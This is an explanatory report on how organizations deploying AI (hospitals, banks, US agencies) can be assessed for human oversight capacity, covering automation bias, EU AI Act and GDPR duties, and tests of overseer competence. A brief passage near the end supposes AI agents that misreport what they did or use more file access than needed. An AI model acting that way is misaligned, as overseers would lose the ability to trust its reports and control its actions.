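# Assessing whether an organization can oversee the AI it uses

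## What a deployer needs in order to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks use it to score loan applicants and employers use it to rank candidates. In most of these settings, someone on the staff is responsible for noticing bad outputs and acting on them. Ethical guidelines call for this oversight, and laws such as the EU AI Act require it for some uses. Whether a particular hospital or bank can provide it is a separate question from how good the AI is.

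Two organizations usually share the work of overseeing an AI system. The *provider* develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. For example, a company that sells scan-reading software is a provider, and a hospital that buys the software is a deployer. The provider can build in a stop control, display a confidence score and list known weak spots in a manual. But only the deployer chooses who watches the system (the *overseer*), how much time they have for each case, and whether anyone listens when they object. A deployer's *oversight capacity* is its ability to notice when an AI system is going wrong and to act in time to prevent or limit harm.

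### One tool in two hospitals

Suppose a city hospital and a district hospital buy the same tool for reading CT scans of the head. For each scan, the tool estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull, marks the suspect region and moves worrying scans to the top of the radiologists' worklist. In the provider's tests, it found 95% of bleeds.

At the city hospital, a radiologist opens every scan, whether or not the tool has flagged it. She knows that the tool does badly on patients who have recently had brain surgery, and she can change its draft report herself. A senior colleague reviews her disagreements with the tool every month. At the district hospital, a doctor covers the night alone. He has had no training on the tool and treats a scan without a flag as clear. If the tool misses a bleed, the city hospital has a fair chance of finding it, but the district hospital will probably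 send the patient home.

The provider's figure helps estimate how many bleeds the tool will miss, but only if the hospital's scanners and patients resemble those in the tests. What happens to the patients whose bleeds it misses depends on the hospital. Yet at a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review which found that evaluators mostly examined the technology in isolation. At the same event, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that most users are not AI experts and will need training to know when to override a recommendation. An *override* is an overseer's decision to reject or change an AI output.

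### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest current account of the subject. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed its framework out of a week-long seminar. They define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

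Because the definition requires oversight to be deliberate, catching a mistake by luck does not qualify. A nurse who happens to spot one has done something useful, but the hospital can count it as oversight only if it had given the nurse that duty, trained them and given them a place in the organization. Gaube and colleagues also set a demanding standard for effectiveness, which they judge by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A policy document and a named overseer do not meet that standard by themselves.

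The framework has two layers. The *task layer* is the work itself: the scan, the software, the doctor who uses it, and the protocols and computer systems around them. The *oversight layer* consists of the people who watch all of this, their tools, and the rules they work under. Overseers therefore supervise more than the model, and when they find a problem, they may need to change a rota or a protocol rather than the software. One person can have a role in both layers. The city radiologist is in the task layer when she uses the tool to make a diagnosis, and in the oversight layer when she checks whether the tool is right.

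Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the report on her current patient. In *systemic oversight*, senior radiologists and safety staff review many cases over weeks or months, looking for patterns that no single scan would reveal, such as a jump in false alarms after a software update or misses concentrated in one group of patients. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it, or press the provider to retrain it. In *compliance oversight*, compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators check the tool's use against its approved purpose and the hospital's legal and contractual duties. They can order changes or withdraw approval.

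People at each level repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and watching the effect. The levels also rely on information from one another, and a deployer can lose much of it when people don't pass it on. For example, if a radiologist corrects the same error every night without reporting it, she protects her own patients, but the safety team can't find the pattern and the colleague on the next shift gets no warning.

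### Five preconditions, applied to the hospitals

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for effective oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervention. They build on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power (she can change what the system does or what follows from it), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and the remedies), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They also hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the result. On this account, a hospital cannot make the night doctor answerable for the tool's mistakes just by writing his name on a form if he cannot see or stop them.

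The 2026 list turns these conditions into questions that someone could put to a deployer.

*Is the information available?* The overseer needs to see signs of a problem early enough to act on them. A radiologist needs the original images as well as the tool's output, earlier scans, the patient's history and a reasonably reliable confidence score. The radiologist also needs to know whether the tool ran at all. Gaube and colleagues mention technical failures in which images never reach the AI server. If the district hospital's worklist displays only positive flags, the radiologist can't distinguish a scan the tool never received from one it analyzed and did not flag.

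*Does the overseer detect it?* An overseer can miss a cue that is on the screen. Cluttered displays, short viewing times and tiredness make cues harder to notice, and users learn to ignore a tool that raises many false alarms. Long stretches of passive watching are a particular problem because people are poor at staying alert when almost nothing happens. The district doctor, who waits for a flag, is more exposed to this problem than the city radiologist, who reads each scan herself.

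*Does the overseer interpret it correctly?* Suppose the doctor notices a bright patch where the tool reported nothing. It may be blood or a harmless calcification, and he has to weigh his own reading against the tool's. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it, can affect this judgment. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of the bias, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By that description, the bias also causes harm before interpretation, because a person who relies on the output stops looking for evidence against it.

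Automation bias is most likely with systems that work well. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but its overseers may also be less likely to catch the ones that remain, which makes it hard to infer oversight capacity from the tool's test score.

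*Is the overseer able to act?* Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers under this heading. Willingness is easy to overlook, but a doctor who must justify every override in writing, and who doubts that he could defend it, may let a questionable output stand. Someone who both uses the tool and oversees it can also have conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. A radiologist with a target for reports per hour faces a similar conflict. Coordination can fail even when everyone is willing. In Gaube and colleagues' own hiring example, each of the two designated overseers might have left a problem to the other.

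*Is the intervention feasible?* The action has to exist, fit the problem and not be too disruptive to take at that moment. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to work, such as a broken stop button, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Hospitals are likely to face the unattractive kind more often. The district doctor can ignore one output without disrupting work, but switching the tool off for the night is harder if the hospital has come to depend on it to sort the queue. He can't retrain the model, because that is the provider's job.

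The framework is also harder to apply to newer systems, for which oversight may be less feasible. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Where several agents interact, Gaube and colleagues concede that the real-time oversight they mainly describe may be infeasible, and that deployers may have to set limits in advance on what the agents can do.

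The list is based on the judgment of specialists, who tried it out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. This exercise is good evidence that the questions reveal problems on paper, but it is no evidence that deployers who satisfy all five have fewer accidents. The list also sets no threshold for how much information or authority is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. That is reasonable, but someone still has to work out how to measure whether a deployer has enough of each.

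### Three ways oversight can work

Part of the difficulty in measuring is that overseers reduce harm in different ways. Gaube and colleagues name three, in rising order of difficulty.

*Handover* means that a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. It works only if that person understands the situation quickly enough to carry on safely. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues discuss a remote overseer in charge of a fleet of driverless vehicles in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar behind the framework. The overseer does not watch continuously, so a request from a vehicle in difficulty interrupts whatever they were doing. They then need to know at once where the vehicle is, why it sent the request and what the choices are. A deployer has to test handover by staging one. The hospital would switch the tool off without notice, on practice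 cases, and measure how fast and how well the staff read scans unaided.

*Error detection* means that the overseer notices bad outputs while the system is running. An outage drill can't test this, because an outage is obvious, while a missed bleed looks like a normal result. Testing it requires scans with known answers, including some that the tool got wrong, and a count of how many of those errors the radiologist notices and corrects.

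The most demanding way is *synergy*, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Catching errors is not enough, because overseers also introduce some. Suppose a tool gives a yes or no answer on 1,000 scans and is wrong on 50. A radiologist who distrusts the tool corrects 40 of these errors but also overrides 60 correct answers. The hospital ends up with 70 wrong answers, 20 more than if it had used the tool alone. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare the radiologist alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

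A deployer has to decide what it expects of its overseers before it can choose how to test them. Good results on one kind of test do not carry over to another. For example, a team that reads scans well during an outage may still accept the tool's mistakes when it is working normally.

### Evidence of structure, process and outcome

Health care has faced a similar measurement problem for much longer. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the evidence about the quality of medical care into structure (what an organization has in place), process (what its staff do) and outcome (what results). Berwick and Fox (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, judge that these concepts remain central to the field. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's health-quality agency, gives the share of board-certified physicians as a structural measure,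 the share of diabetic patients who had their blood sugar tested as a process measure, and deaths after surgery as an outcome measure.

The same division applies to overseeing AI. The district hospital's written override procedure is structure evidence. The share of the tool's known errors that the hospital's doctors correct is process evidence, and the number of patients harmed because nobody caught a bleed that the tool missed is outcome evidence.

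Outcomes are hard to interpret as a measure of oversight, even though Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by the harm it prevents. AHRQ cautions that an outcome has many causes, many of them beyond the control of the hospital or doctor. Interpretation is even harder when there are few cases. If the district hospital sees 40 brain bleeds a year, a tool that finds 95 in 100 will miss about two of them. A year without a disaster could mean that the doctors are vigilant, or that both patients came back the next morning with a worse headache and had a second scan in time.

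Structure is far cheaper to check, and inspectors can do it with a list. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, sketch such a list: the overseer has had training, has been warned about overtrust and has a stop button. They fear that inspectors who tick these items would assume that oversight is effective without establishing that it is. The alternative is to observe overseers at work and record whether they detect errors, intervene when they should and override correctly. This yields process evidence, but it requires specialists in human behaviour and a good deal of money. The results may not transfer to another setting, and a software update or staff change may mean repeating the exercise.

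Langer and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which an inspector starts with the checklist and turns to empirical tests where the results are not clear enough. But a hospital can clearly satisfy the checklist and still be unable to oversee its tool. If the district doctor has taken a half-day course and has a stop button on his screen, the hospital meets every item on the list, even if he still treats scans without a flag as clear. The inspector would then have no reason to run the tests.

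## What the law requires of deployers

The EU AI Act puts duties on deployers as well as on providers. Most of these duties concern *high-risk AI systems*, a category covering uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* reworded some of the duties and postponed most of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act. Deployers in Europe must also follow an older data protection rule on automated decisions, and US federal agencies have their own rules for AI that seriously affects people.

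### Overseers, monitoring and incidents

Article 26 of the Act contains most of the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. The district hospital described earlier would probably fail on training, because its night doctor has had none on the scan tool. Support is harder to judge. One doctor covering a whole night may have little time for each scan, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per overseer, and it leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, asked whether the Act's oversight rules support fairer decisions and concluded that they do so only in part. Their reasons include the lack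 of provisions on how organizations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it suspects that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act). It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. Serious incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a death after a missed bleed could qualify.

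A deployer's duty to suspend an AI system begins only when the deployer has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and its duty to report an incident begins only once it has identified one. A hospital that never compares its AI tool's results with patients' later diagnoses will find few incidents and so report few, which means an empty incident file does not prove good oversight.

A bank or other financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, so an inspector would have to judge its monitoring of a credit-scoring tool largely by those rules.

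Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. These logs may be of limited use for judging oversight. For example, if a radiologist corrects the tool's draft in the hospital's own reporting software, the tool's log may contain the draft but not her corrections.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists what the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do:

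- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

The list is close to the five preconditions of Gaube and colleagues, but the duty falls on the provider, who must supply a system that makes these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate".

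The human oversight requirement applies to the deployer mainly through the provider's instructions. The provider can build an oversight measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If the manual for a district hospital's scan tool states that a radiologist must read every scan, flagged or not, the hospital breaches Article 26 whenever its doctor treats an unflagged scan as clear without that reading. If the manual asks only for appropriate human review, the hospital can argue much more easily that it complied.

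The Act sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

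### AI literacy and impact assessments

Article 4 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Union justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller companies in particular.

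Before the rewording, an inspector could have asked whether a deployer's staff knew enough; now the deployer can answer by showing what training it offered. Article 26 keeps the stricter standard for people who oversee high-risk systems, who must still have the necessary competence. The law no longer sets how much the many other people who use AI at work must know.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use a system for a high-risk use listed in the Act's Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. So a bank has to do the assessment for its credit-scoring tool, but a clothing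 retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not. The two hospitals would not have to do one for their scan tool either, if it counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

In the assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It also describes how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialize, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer does not have to show that the oversight it describes works. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop. It can rely on an assessment from a similar earlier case, or on one by the provider. Since July 2026 the Act has also allowed it to include parts of a data protection impact assessment, which saves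 work but may bring in text written with other risks in mind.

### What an inspector could ask to see

The requests in this table are inferences from the wording of each duty, because the articles on deployers' duties do not list the evidence an inspector should collect.

| Duty | What an inspector could ask to see | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions (Art. 26) | The manual, the local procedure, and a sample of cases | Structure; process if the inspector checks the cases |
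| Assign capable overseers (Art. 26) | Names, rota, training records, written authority to override | Structure |
| Enable overseers to understand, override and stop the system (Art. 14(4)) | The screen they work with, and a demonstration of the stop control | Structure; some process from the demonstration |
| Confirm biometric matches twice (Art. 14(5)) | Records of both checks, with names and times | Process |
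| Monitor the system (Art. 26) | The monitoring plan and the reviews staff have carried out | Structure from the plan, process from the reviews |
| Suspend use and report (Art. 26) | Notices to the provider and regulator, and the date use stopped | Process; the incidents themselves are outcomes |
| Keep logs (Art. 26) | Six months of logs | Structure; process if they record what overseers did |
| Support AI literacy (Art. 4) | Course material and attendance lists | Structure |
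| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Art. 27) | The completed template and proof that the regulator received it | Structure |

Most of the documents a deployer must have are structure evidence, and some of the process evidence is weak. For example, two names on a biometric match don't prove that the second person looked at the images before agreeing with the first. The biggest gap is that none of these duties expressly requires a deployer to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch. An inspector could ask for that figure, but a deployer could meet every requirement in the table without having it.

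### When the duties apply

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028, so the hospitals have longer to prepare than the bank.

If a system was already on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union made clear that this exemption covers the whole type and model, including units sold later. A private hospital could therefore buy the scan tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the provider first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed it. Many AI products may lose the exemption because they are updated frequently. Systems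 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whatever their age.

The rules for products may also become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit certain articles of the Act for those products, including Article 14 but not Article 26.

A deployer that wants to prepare has little official guidance on what competence or support means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help an organization work out whether its system is high-risk, but they don't explain how to oversee it. They were due in February 2026 but came late, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The consultation on them ran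 until 23 June, with no date for a final version. The July 2026 regulation adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but gives no deadline for that part.

Technical standards are also late, which the European Union gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The EU describes these standards as technical solutions for *providers*, so they may not settle what a deployer such as a hospital or bank has to do. A separate international standard may be more useful to deployers. In mid-2025, Corrêa and colleagues reported that the International Organization for Standardization was drafting guidelines on human oversight for organizations of every type.

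### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether this right applies therefore depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. One exception is explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

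The word "solely" lets a lender or employer stay outside the rule by having a person make the decision. This gives them an incentive to add someone who merely approves the computer's output. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities ruled out such token involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

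The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this way out in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and it relied on the finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Corrêa and colleagues cite the judgment as linking human intervention to fairness. The judgment also suggests measuring how often the people in charge depart from the score, which the AI Act does not require. This is process evidence, but a low rate would not by itself show poor oversight, since a lender might follow nearly every score because the scores are good.

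The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI sets similar conditions. Reviewers must take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the idea into statute by treating a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority, which held a consultation on meaningful human intervention in 2025, also drew attention to working conditions such as unclear screens and time pressure. Time pressure can lead reviewers to approve everything, even when they have full formal authority to refuse.

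The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act as meaning that human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change what the system is for. A bank whose loan officers really do reconsider each score may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But from December 2027 its scoring tool will still be high-risk under the AI Act, and the officers will need the competence and support that Article 26 of that Act requires.

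### The US memorandum and its 2026 deadline

The US government has already had to put similar duties into practice under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run, issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements.

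For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance and provide human oversight suited to the use. Where practicable, it also needs a fail-safe that limits the harm from a failure. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, to appeal.

Two of these requirements go further than the EU's Articles 4 and 27. Agencies must periodically train *and assess* operators on the specific system they use, so a general course on AI is not enough. Someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system must also review the impact assessment, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. But OMB sets no pass mark for operators and lets each agency decide how often to train them.

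Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless they had a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Under the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, agencies must also follow the practices for high-impact hiring tools or request a waiver.

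When the deadline passed, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers varied widely, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. NASA said that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department listed two high-impact uses without information on an appeal process. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither answered nor published an update.

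Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not mandatory even without the waiver.

Agencies may have had little need for waivers because they could change a system's label instead. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, which freed them from the requirements. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* found that Health and Human Services had labeled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, while Veterans Affairs had labeled 59% of its uses that way. Under the Biden administration's version of the rules, Health and Human Services had applied the label "safety-impacting" to a tool that extracts data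 about separated migrant children and their parents. The department now argued that the tool only pulled facts from notices and was not a principal basis for decisions. That may be correct, and Copilot may well be low-risk when most staff use it. But the published reasons are short, and an outsider can't check them without knowing what staff do with the output.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool without explanation and erased the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate reader back to "pilot", although the department had earlier described it as operational since September 2025. Pilot status exempts small,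 short trials from the minimum practices. Not every change reduced the agency's duties. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described how it managed the risks.

The deadline made agencies write down what they were doing, and it coincided with the withdrawal of some systems. But a completed inventory field is only structure evidence. It doesn't show, for example, whether the operators of Veterans Affairs' tool for reviewing colonoscopies notice when it is wrong.

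### Can anyone verify that overseers are capable?

The difficulty is greatest for automation bias, which the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both, because the bias occurs at the deployer and many of its known causes depend largely on the deployer, including workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

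Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat their duty under Article 14 as a matter of notification, so that an on-screen warning about over-relying on the tool would be enough, whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour. They prefer to read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce over-reliance. They admit that this would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that over-reliance had occurred. A single mistaken approval does not prove it, as an attentive person could have made the same mistake. Many decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with. An inspector can find out later whether a patient had a brain bleed, but not so easily whether an employer rejected the best candidate.

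A stricter duty could also harm deployers and the people they make decisions about. Providers that fear blame for over-reliance might design their tools to make overseers doubt every output, and overseers would then reject correct outputs more often.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, is more pessimistic about inspection. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present, and Bauer argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. A regulator sees only that the deployer assigned and trained someone. Bauer instead proposes a contract in which the seller of an AI-assisted service promises to pay if the service fails, because that promise would be expensive for a seller without real human backup. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and so has a professional interest in how companies prove human oversight. The contract would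 pay only for failures the client can prove, so it would not cover errors that nobody notices.

Bauer's own evidence shows that the problem is somewhat less hopeless than this suggests. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The researchers could count those errors because they had a reference answer for each scan, and a hospital could test its own staff the same way.

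There is still a good case for flexible wording. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves warn against prescribing the same awareness measures for every high-risk system, because what causes the bias in one setting may matter little in another. A rule that suits a radiology department could be unreasonable for a small company that uses AI to sort twenty job applications a year. The EU's argument for loosening Article 4 rests on similar concerns about smaller firms.

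But the law could let deployers choose how to prepare their overseers and still require them to show results. A hospital, for example, could choose its own training, rota and screen layout but have to report how many known errors its radiologists catch. Laux and Ruschemeier propose a more modest step: the coming standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Others want the law to require tests of the overseers themselves.

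## Whether staff know enough to oversee the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers but leaves deployers to work out what those people should know. A doctor who oversees the head-scan tool needs three kinds of knowledge. He has to know the subject, which here means reading CT scans. He has to know how this tool tends to fail, for example on patients who have recently had brain surgery. He also has to know how to intervene, including how to change a draft report and whom to call at night if the tool stops working. A hospital should test each kind of knowledge separately, because a good radiologist may know nothing about the tool and the technician who installed it may be unable to read a scan.

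### Testing each kind of knowledge

The hospital can test the doctor's subject knowledge by having him read old scans without the tool and scoring his readings against the confirmed diagnoses. A medical license is weaker evidence because it records what he could do when he qualified.

Subject knowledge gives only limited protection against a tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters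 made up the suggestions, so the results do not predict how often radiologists would follow a real product's errors.

To find out whether a doctor knows how the tool fails, the hospital can show him scans without the tool's output, ask where he expects the tool to go wrong, and compare his answers with the tool's actual results. To mark this test, the hospital has to know the tool's weak spots. The provider's manual should list some of them. A *local evaluation*, in which the deployer measures the system's performance on its own cases, can reveal others. The hospital also has to revise the test after a software update, which may remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

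An examiner can best test knowledge of the procedure at the workstation, by asking the doctor to correct a draft, report a fault and switch the tool off in a training copy of the software. This shows whether the doctor can find the right menus, whereas a written quiz would show only whether he remembers the instructions.

### Training records, self-ratings and scored tests

Few deployers are likely to do all of this, because cheaper measures are available.

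| Measure | What it can show | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The hospital offered a course and the doctor attended | Attendance does not prove that he learned anything |
| Self-rated AI literacy | How confident he is, and where he wants help | Confident people may know little |
| Scored knowledge test | Whether he knows facts and principles | He may not apply them during a busy shift |
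| Observed performance | What he does with realistic cases | It is expensive, and results may not carry over to another tool |

Most research on what doctors know about AI relies on self-ratings. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, covers 76 studies that assessed people's knowledge of AI, mostly among physicians and trainees. Participants rated their own knowledge in 66 of them, and researchers scored participants' answers in only ten. The medical students in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (2026) rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand the limitations of the AI system's probabilistic reasoning" on a scale from 1 to 7, and a student could answer 7 without ever having seen the system fail.

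In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan to rate their own knowledge of AI on 15 statements and to answer 25 multiple-choice questions set in realistic situations. One question asked which task suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The self-ratings were only weakly related to the test scores, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strongest correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

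Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 people who rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, and another of 59 who rated themselves low despite near-average scores. A deployer that chose its overseers by self-rating would tend to pick from the first group and pass over the second. When the researchers separately analyzed people with and without previous AI-literacy learning, an overconfident group appeared only among those with previous learning. This doesn't prove that courses cause overconfidence, since people weren't randomly assigned to take them, but it is a reason not to assume that a confident course graduate is competent.

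Other studies have found a similarly weak relationship. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared self-ratings with scored tests and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), which is compatible with no relationship. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating scale, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced a scored test called AICOS, cites research on other subjects that also found little relationship between what people thought they knew and what they actually knew.

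Questionnaires can be more useful when they ask about habits. Verí describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues that covers whether people verify AI outputs, want to understand them and reflect on their use. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. Although this task differs considerably from overseeing a medical or credit-scoring tool, the result links questionnaire answers to how well people performed.

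Scored tests avoid the problem of overconfidence, but most cover AI in general. The short version of AICOS has 12 questions, and the median German-speaking adult gets eight right. According to Verí, another test, GLAT, predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-rated ChatGPT skills did. A hospital could use such a test to find staff who need basic teaching, but not to certify them for the head-scan tool, which neither test covers. In a US Navy robotics course, Bogart and colleagues found that a task modeled on the job revealed more about applied AI skills than generic tests did.

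Some questionnaires assess the whole organization. *trustSense*, which Kioskli and colleagues published in 2025, asks people in different roles about their organization's oversight practices, converts the answers into maturity scores and suggests improvements. This could help a hospital discover that the night staff have never heard of an override procedure that managers believe is in place. But the scores depend on what people report, and the questionnaire doesn't test whether anyone can find an error in an AI output. The district hospital could score well because it has a written procedure and a manager who believes, rightly or wrongly, that doctors follow it.

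Overseeing AI agents requires skills that existing tests hardly cover. Overseers have to give an agent no more access than it needs, notice when new information has made its plan wrong, and decide whether to let it continue, return to an earlier state or start again. They also have to check that the agent did what it reports having done. Verí examined 24 publications and found no validated test of an individual's ability to do all of this. He proposes combining a knowledge test, measures of how people verify outputs and how much they rely on them, and a realistic task from the person's own job. Under his proposal, a good knowledge score would not make up for giving an agent permission to change files during a task that only required reading them. That rule is sensible for safety-critical work, where an average can hide a dangerous gap, but Verí has not tested the combination or set pass marks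 for it.

### What firms know about the AI they buy

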